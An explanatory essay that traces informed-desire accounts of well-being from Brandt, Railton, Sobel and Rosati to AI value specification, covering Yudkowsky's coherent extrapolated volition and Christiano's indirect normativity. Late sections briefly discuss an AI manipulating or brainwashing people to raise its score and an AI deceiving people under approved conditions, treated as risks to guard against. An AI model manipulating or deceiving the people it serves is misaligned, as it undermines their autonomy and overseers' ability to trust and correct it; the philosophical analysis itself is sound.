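In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt assessed people's desires by imagining a person who repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant facts that science and logic can supply. He called this process *cognitive psychotherapy*. It is meant to change desires through facts alone, without anyone telling the person what to want. A desire is rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would fade. For example, a man might avoid all dogs because one bit him as a child. His aversion is irrational if it would end once he had thought often enough about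 how rarely dogs bite.

But vividly imagining facts can also destroy a sensible desire. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described someone who dwells on other people's digestion and loses the wish to eat in company. By Brandt's test, that wish was irrational all along. Brandt could accept this, since he was proposing a new meaning for "rational" rather than describing the ordinary one. But then someone who enjoys dinner with friends would have little reason to worry about being irrational in his sense.

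In two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*, Peter Railton made the fully informed person an adviser to their actual self. In his view, a person's good is what their fully informed self would want their actual self to want, if the informed self were about to take the actual self's place.

Suppose Ana loves wild mushrooms but can't tell the edible ones from the poisonous ones. A fully informed Ana could, so she would want to pick her own and would have no use for a field guide. Railton's last step is to ask what the informed Ana would want for the real Ana. The informed Ana knows that the real Ana can't identify mushrooms, so she would want her to buy the guide or get her mushrooms from a shop. Without this step, Ana's good would be whatever her informed self wanted for herself, so it would be good for the real Ana to eat what she finds in the woods and pointless for her to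 own a guide.

### Living every life before judging it

An adviser who compares whole lives has to know what each is like. People who refuse Nozick's experience machine, for instance, are judging a life they have only read about. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could have all this knowledge at once in a form that allows a fair comparison.

The adviser could learn about lives from reports, but a report conveys little to someone who has never had an experience like the one it describes. The adviser could instead live each life, but then the order matters, because some lives depend on not knowing about other lives. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never known any other way of living. After twenty years in a city, the adviser can no longer find out what that life is like. If the Amish life comes first, the adviser will see the city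 as a newcomer from an Amish community would.

Even ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different orders (10 × 9 × … × 1). If the adviser's final preferences depend on the order, there is no single answer to what the informed person would want. More information wouldn't settle the question, because every order includes the same ten lives.

The adviser might instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. They would then start each life fresh, but would still compare the lives with one mind and one personality. A memory of never having known anything else changes once the adviser also remembers nine other lives. How they feel about that memory will also depend on their character at the end.

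Sobel also worried that someone with a vastly richer mind might regard an ordinary life much as we regard severe brain damage, and might prefer that the actual person die rather than live it.

One reply is that most choices require much less than full information. A person choosing between two jobs in the same town doesn't need to know what life in a monastery is like. They need only enough information that learning more would not change their choice. This reply works for everyday decisions, but not for the decision whether to enter a monastery.

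Another reply is to replace the single adviser with a kind of parliament of informed selves, which Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson considered in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). No member would need to hold every life in mind, but someone would have to decide who gets a seat and how the votes are counted.

Sobel himself later defended the appeal to informed desires. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch had asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things valuable should correct those desires first. We read a thermometer under good conditions because it then gives a better measure of a temperature that exists anyway. If desires create value, there is no existing value for corrected desires to measure. Sobel answered in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information lets people respond to an option as it really is. A diner who orders a stew, wrongly believing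 that it contains no fish, wanted a different stew. This is a good reason to correct false beliefs, but it doesn't solve the problem of order, which doesn't involve false beliefs.

### Whether the informed self still speaks for the actual person

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises the related difficulty that fully appreciating a life may require a certain character. A timid person can't know what boldness feels like while remaining timid, so an adviser who understood every life would have had to become someone quite different from the person they advise.

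Suppose a woman's greatest pleasure is singing in a village choir. Her fully informed self, who has experienced a thousand other lives, finds the choir dull and wants her to want to travel. Neither of them is mistaken about the facts, but the woman may feel that this advice comes from a stranger who shares her memories.

Railton's defenders can reply that the adviser knows how much the choir means to her and is choosing for her as she is now. Good parents do something similar when they give a child a toy they would find boring. But good parents also care about what the child enjoys, and full information alone doesn't guarantee that the adviser will care in this way.

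Rosati added a second condition in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). For something to be good for a person, she must be someone who would want it for herself under ideal conditions and who, when thinking clearly in ordinary circumstances, cares about what she would want under those conditions. This gives the choir singer a say in who advises her, but it also gives one to a bigot, who might reject any adviser who had got to know the people he despises.

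### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) looked for a goal that would be safe to give an AI far more capable than people. He proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want under better conditions. The essay begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has respected his decision but not his *volition*, which was to have the diamond.

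Most questions are further from what a person already wants. Fred turns out to be a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is how a powerful AI should be programmed. He would need years of education to answer, and different Freds might come out of it with different answers. Yudkowsky uses three terms for how an extrapolation like this can become unreliable:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.
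- *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't, is muddled about bananas.

The better conditions go beyond full information:

| Condition | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|
| People know more | Fred learns which box contains the diamond |
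| They think faster or better | Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks thinks for another week and finds a simple way |
| They are more like the people they wish they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded |
| They have grown up further together | The extrapolation includes people's influence on one another, instead of imagining each of them alone in a padded cell |

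The third condition marks a difference from Brandt. Fred might still hate Steve after learning any number of facts about him, but his hatred doesn't count because Fred doesn't want to be someone who acts on it.

The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, meaning that many of them strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10%, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if each person's wish counted in proportion to its strength, the minority would win whenever its wishes were more than six times as strong as the majority's. That rule would require a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes.

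Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. In Yudkowsky's view, that is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it may not be a reason to fill everyone's life with them. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the matter open, ask a programmer or shut itself down.

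Yudkowsky changed part of this within two days and left the change in the text. He came to think his rules for weighing agreement described a pleasant world to live in but might not belong in the AI's first program. If that program required compromise on everything, people would have to compromise even on whether to drop that requirement. The first program's main job is to work out what program humanity would want in its place. It should also check whether Fred wants a given desire to count at all, which gives the actual person a say, much as Rosati's second condition does.

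Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is more cautious about when to use the idea. He recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can make an advanced AI pursue a complicated goal. He also sets more demanding conditions, under which people would know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, understand themselves perfectly and have better self-control.

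### A definition by simulated deliberation

Yudkowsky's essay leaves the extrapolation itself as "something complicated". The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define one precisely enough to write down as mathematics. *Indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, defines the procedure as the deliberation of one simulated person. The construction goes roughly as follows:

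1. Researchers choose a person and record in detail what she perceives and how she responds.
2. They define a model of her, *M*, as the simplest program that would have given the same responses to the same inputs.
3. They describe an environment, *E*, which is also a program. In it, the simulated person has a computer of practically unlimited power and as much time as she likes. She can study, run experiments, and simulate other people or copies of herself to consult.
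4. When she is ready, she gives a rule that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. This rule is a *utility function*, *U*.
5. The AI chooses the actions that it expects to lead to the highest value of *U*.

In symbols, *U* = *E*(*M*), the output of the environment when the model of the person is placed in it.

This simulation would take far more computing power than exists, but nobody has to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count them, but the definition is exact, and mathematicians can estimate that about one in every 8.8 × 10²⁹ numbers below that limit is prime. The AI would likewise have to estimate what the simulated person would conclude. It might be confident that she would prefer a thriving city to a burning one, and very unsure what she would say about the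 distant future. Unlike the mathematicians, it would have no theorem for working out how accurate its estimates are.

The simulated person doesn't need full information at the start, because she decides what to find out. Armstrong and Mindermann identified another problem, which is that even a complete record of a person's behaviour isn't enough to separate her values from her mistakes. The construction avoids this problem because the model only has to predict her behaviour. The claim that her final answer deserves to be followed is still a normative assumption.

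Christiano claimed only that this was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to a terrible outcome if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

### Errors in the model of the person

One way to sort the problems with such a procedure is to ask whether a perfect model of the person would remove them. Those it would remove come from errors about the person, and any that remain raise doubts about the ideal of full information.

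*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that any mathematical model of a brain will contain errors, and errors in *M* misrepresent the person. Small errors add up over a long deliberation. If each of the model's responses has a 99.9% chance of matching the real person's, the chance that 1,000 in a row will match is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. For 10,000 responses, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

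These figures overstate the problem, because different responses can still lead to the same conclusion. Real people aren't that consistent either, as the repeated survey in the interview study showed.

In the discussion *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano argues that the fragility of minds helps, because if a slightly wrong model quickly makes bad predictions, the recordings will soon rule it out. This is convincing for errors that show up in the recordings. But the recordings cover a person's ordinary life, and the simulation places her in front of an almost unlimited computer for what may be centuries. Two models could match every recorded response and still behave very differently in the simulation. Centaur, for example, predicted ordinary laboratory choices well but did not behave like a person in a digit memory test.

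Christiano also recommends using an imperfect model of people only to point at their values indirectly. An instruction such as "when the time comes, ask people" depends much less on the model's details than a full list of what people care about would.

### Isolation and long deliberation

A person who thinks alone for a thousand years might become obsessed with one idea, or accept a bad argument because nobody is there to challenge it. A perfect model would predict her conclusion correctly, but it would still be unclear why anyone should follow a conclusion reached in this way. That doubt is about the ideal, not the model's accuracy.

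Company would help the simulated person, but it would also influence her views. She chooses whom to simulate and might choose people who agree with her. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* adds that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings and on how they compete for status. Some of this competition might reward people for refusing to reconsider their views. No group is neutral, so whoever designs the environment influences the result.

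Slow change is harder to judge than madness. The simulated person might approve of who she becomes each year, but after a thousand years she might be someone who would have appalled her at the start. This could be corruption or moral progress. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to reveal which present customs will one day horrify people as racially segregated buses do now. If the procedure rejected every conclusion that shocked the original person, it would reject those discoveries too.

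Christiano later moved away from hypothetical deliberation, partly because people in such strange conditions might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In his revised proposal, the AI keeps real people safe while they work out what they want, and then does it. To discourage the AI from manipulating them along the way, he would ask people at short intervals, such as every hour, how much of what they value was lost when they turned into the person they have become. The AI's final score is

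score = final judgement × (1 − loss₁) × (1 − loss₂) × …

where the final judgement comes from the people once they are wise enough to assess what the AI achieved.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 10,000 hours brings a loss of 0.001% and the final judgement is 0.9. The score is 0.9 × 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.81. If the AI brainwashes someone in one of those hours, for a loss of 99%, the score falls to about 0.008. An average over the hours would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is why Christiano multiplies. The method works only if people can recognise manipulation when they look back at the hour it happened.

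He also saw a difficulty in the judges having interests of their own. People who realise late on that the AI did something wrong early in their history might keep quiet, because reporting it would give the AI reason to choose a different course from the beginning, and they would never exist. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano also considers scoring the AI's actions instead of the worlds they lead to, and leaves open whether this would be satisfactory.

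### Dependence on the starting point

Two perfect simulations of the same woman, one starting on Monday and one on Tuesday, might reach different conclusions because she read a different book first in each. This is Sobel's problem of order again, which is a doubt about the ideal. Both simulations are already accurate, so making them more accurate wouldn't help us choose which to follow. The difference would be an error about the person only if it came from the recordings, for example because they missed something about her on one of the days.

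A designer could run the simulation from many different starting moments and have the AI act only on conclusions that nearly all the runs share. If 98 of 100 runs led to the conclusion that torture is wrong, but the runs split evenly on whether people should settle other planets, the AI would prevent torture and let people decide about space travel. Yudkowsky would handle spread in the results similarly, by keeping options open.

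The procedure is also a starting point. Yudkowsky expected the first program to improve or replace itself, but he acknowledged that different reasonable first programs might lead to different final ones. Each final program might approve of itself, so this approval would not show which was best.

### Disagreement between people

Christiano's construction begins with one person. She can consult as many simulated people as she likes, but she decides how much weight to give their opinions, so the outcome depends heavily on who she is. Yudkowsky's includes everyone, which avoids choosing one person but requires informed people to agree on enough for the AI to act on.

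*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that fully informed people would agree on what to value. It criticises a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's rational arguments and discover that they had always wanted the same thing. According to the paper, people have the detailed moralities of their own cultures, with no shared human core underneath. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

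An earlier paper, *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017), argues that people don't have to agree on everything, since many live with different preferences without conflict. This is true of music and food but less true of blasphemy, where some people want a law that binds everyone and others want no such law. An AI that waits for agreement would do nothing about blasphemy, so whichever side each country's present law favours would keep its advantage.

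Whether informed people would agree is partly a factual question, although nobody can test it. An AI that predicted agreement would be wrong about people if they would in fact have stayed divided. If it correctly predicted division, it would still need a rule for weighing their wishes, and it couldn't get that rule by predicting more accurately.

*Position* (2026) objects to coherent extrapolated volition even if fully informed people would agree with one another. It calls the approach "volitional all the way down", because what people would want is the only test of what is correct. If idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception, an AI following this approach would deceive people. The paper would rule this out whatever people wanted, arguing that honesty, like accuracy and competence, helps with almost any goal.

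One possible answer, from Yudkowsky's essay, is that if an argument for honesty would persuade any open-minded person, it would persuade extrapolated people too, and the AI would be honest. The disagreement is therefore only about cases where fully informed people would still choose to be deceived. For instance, a patient might prefer never to be told how likely her illness is to return. If she has understood everything and concluded that honesty would not help her, the fact that it usually helps people reach their goals is a weak reason to insist on it.
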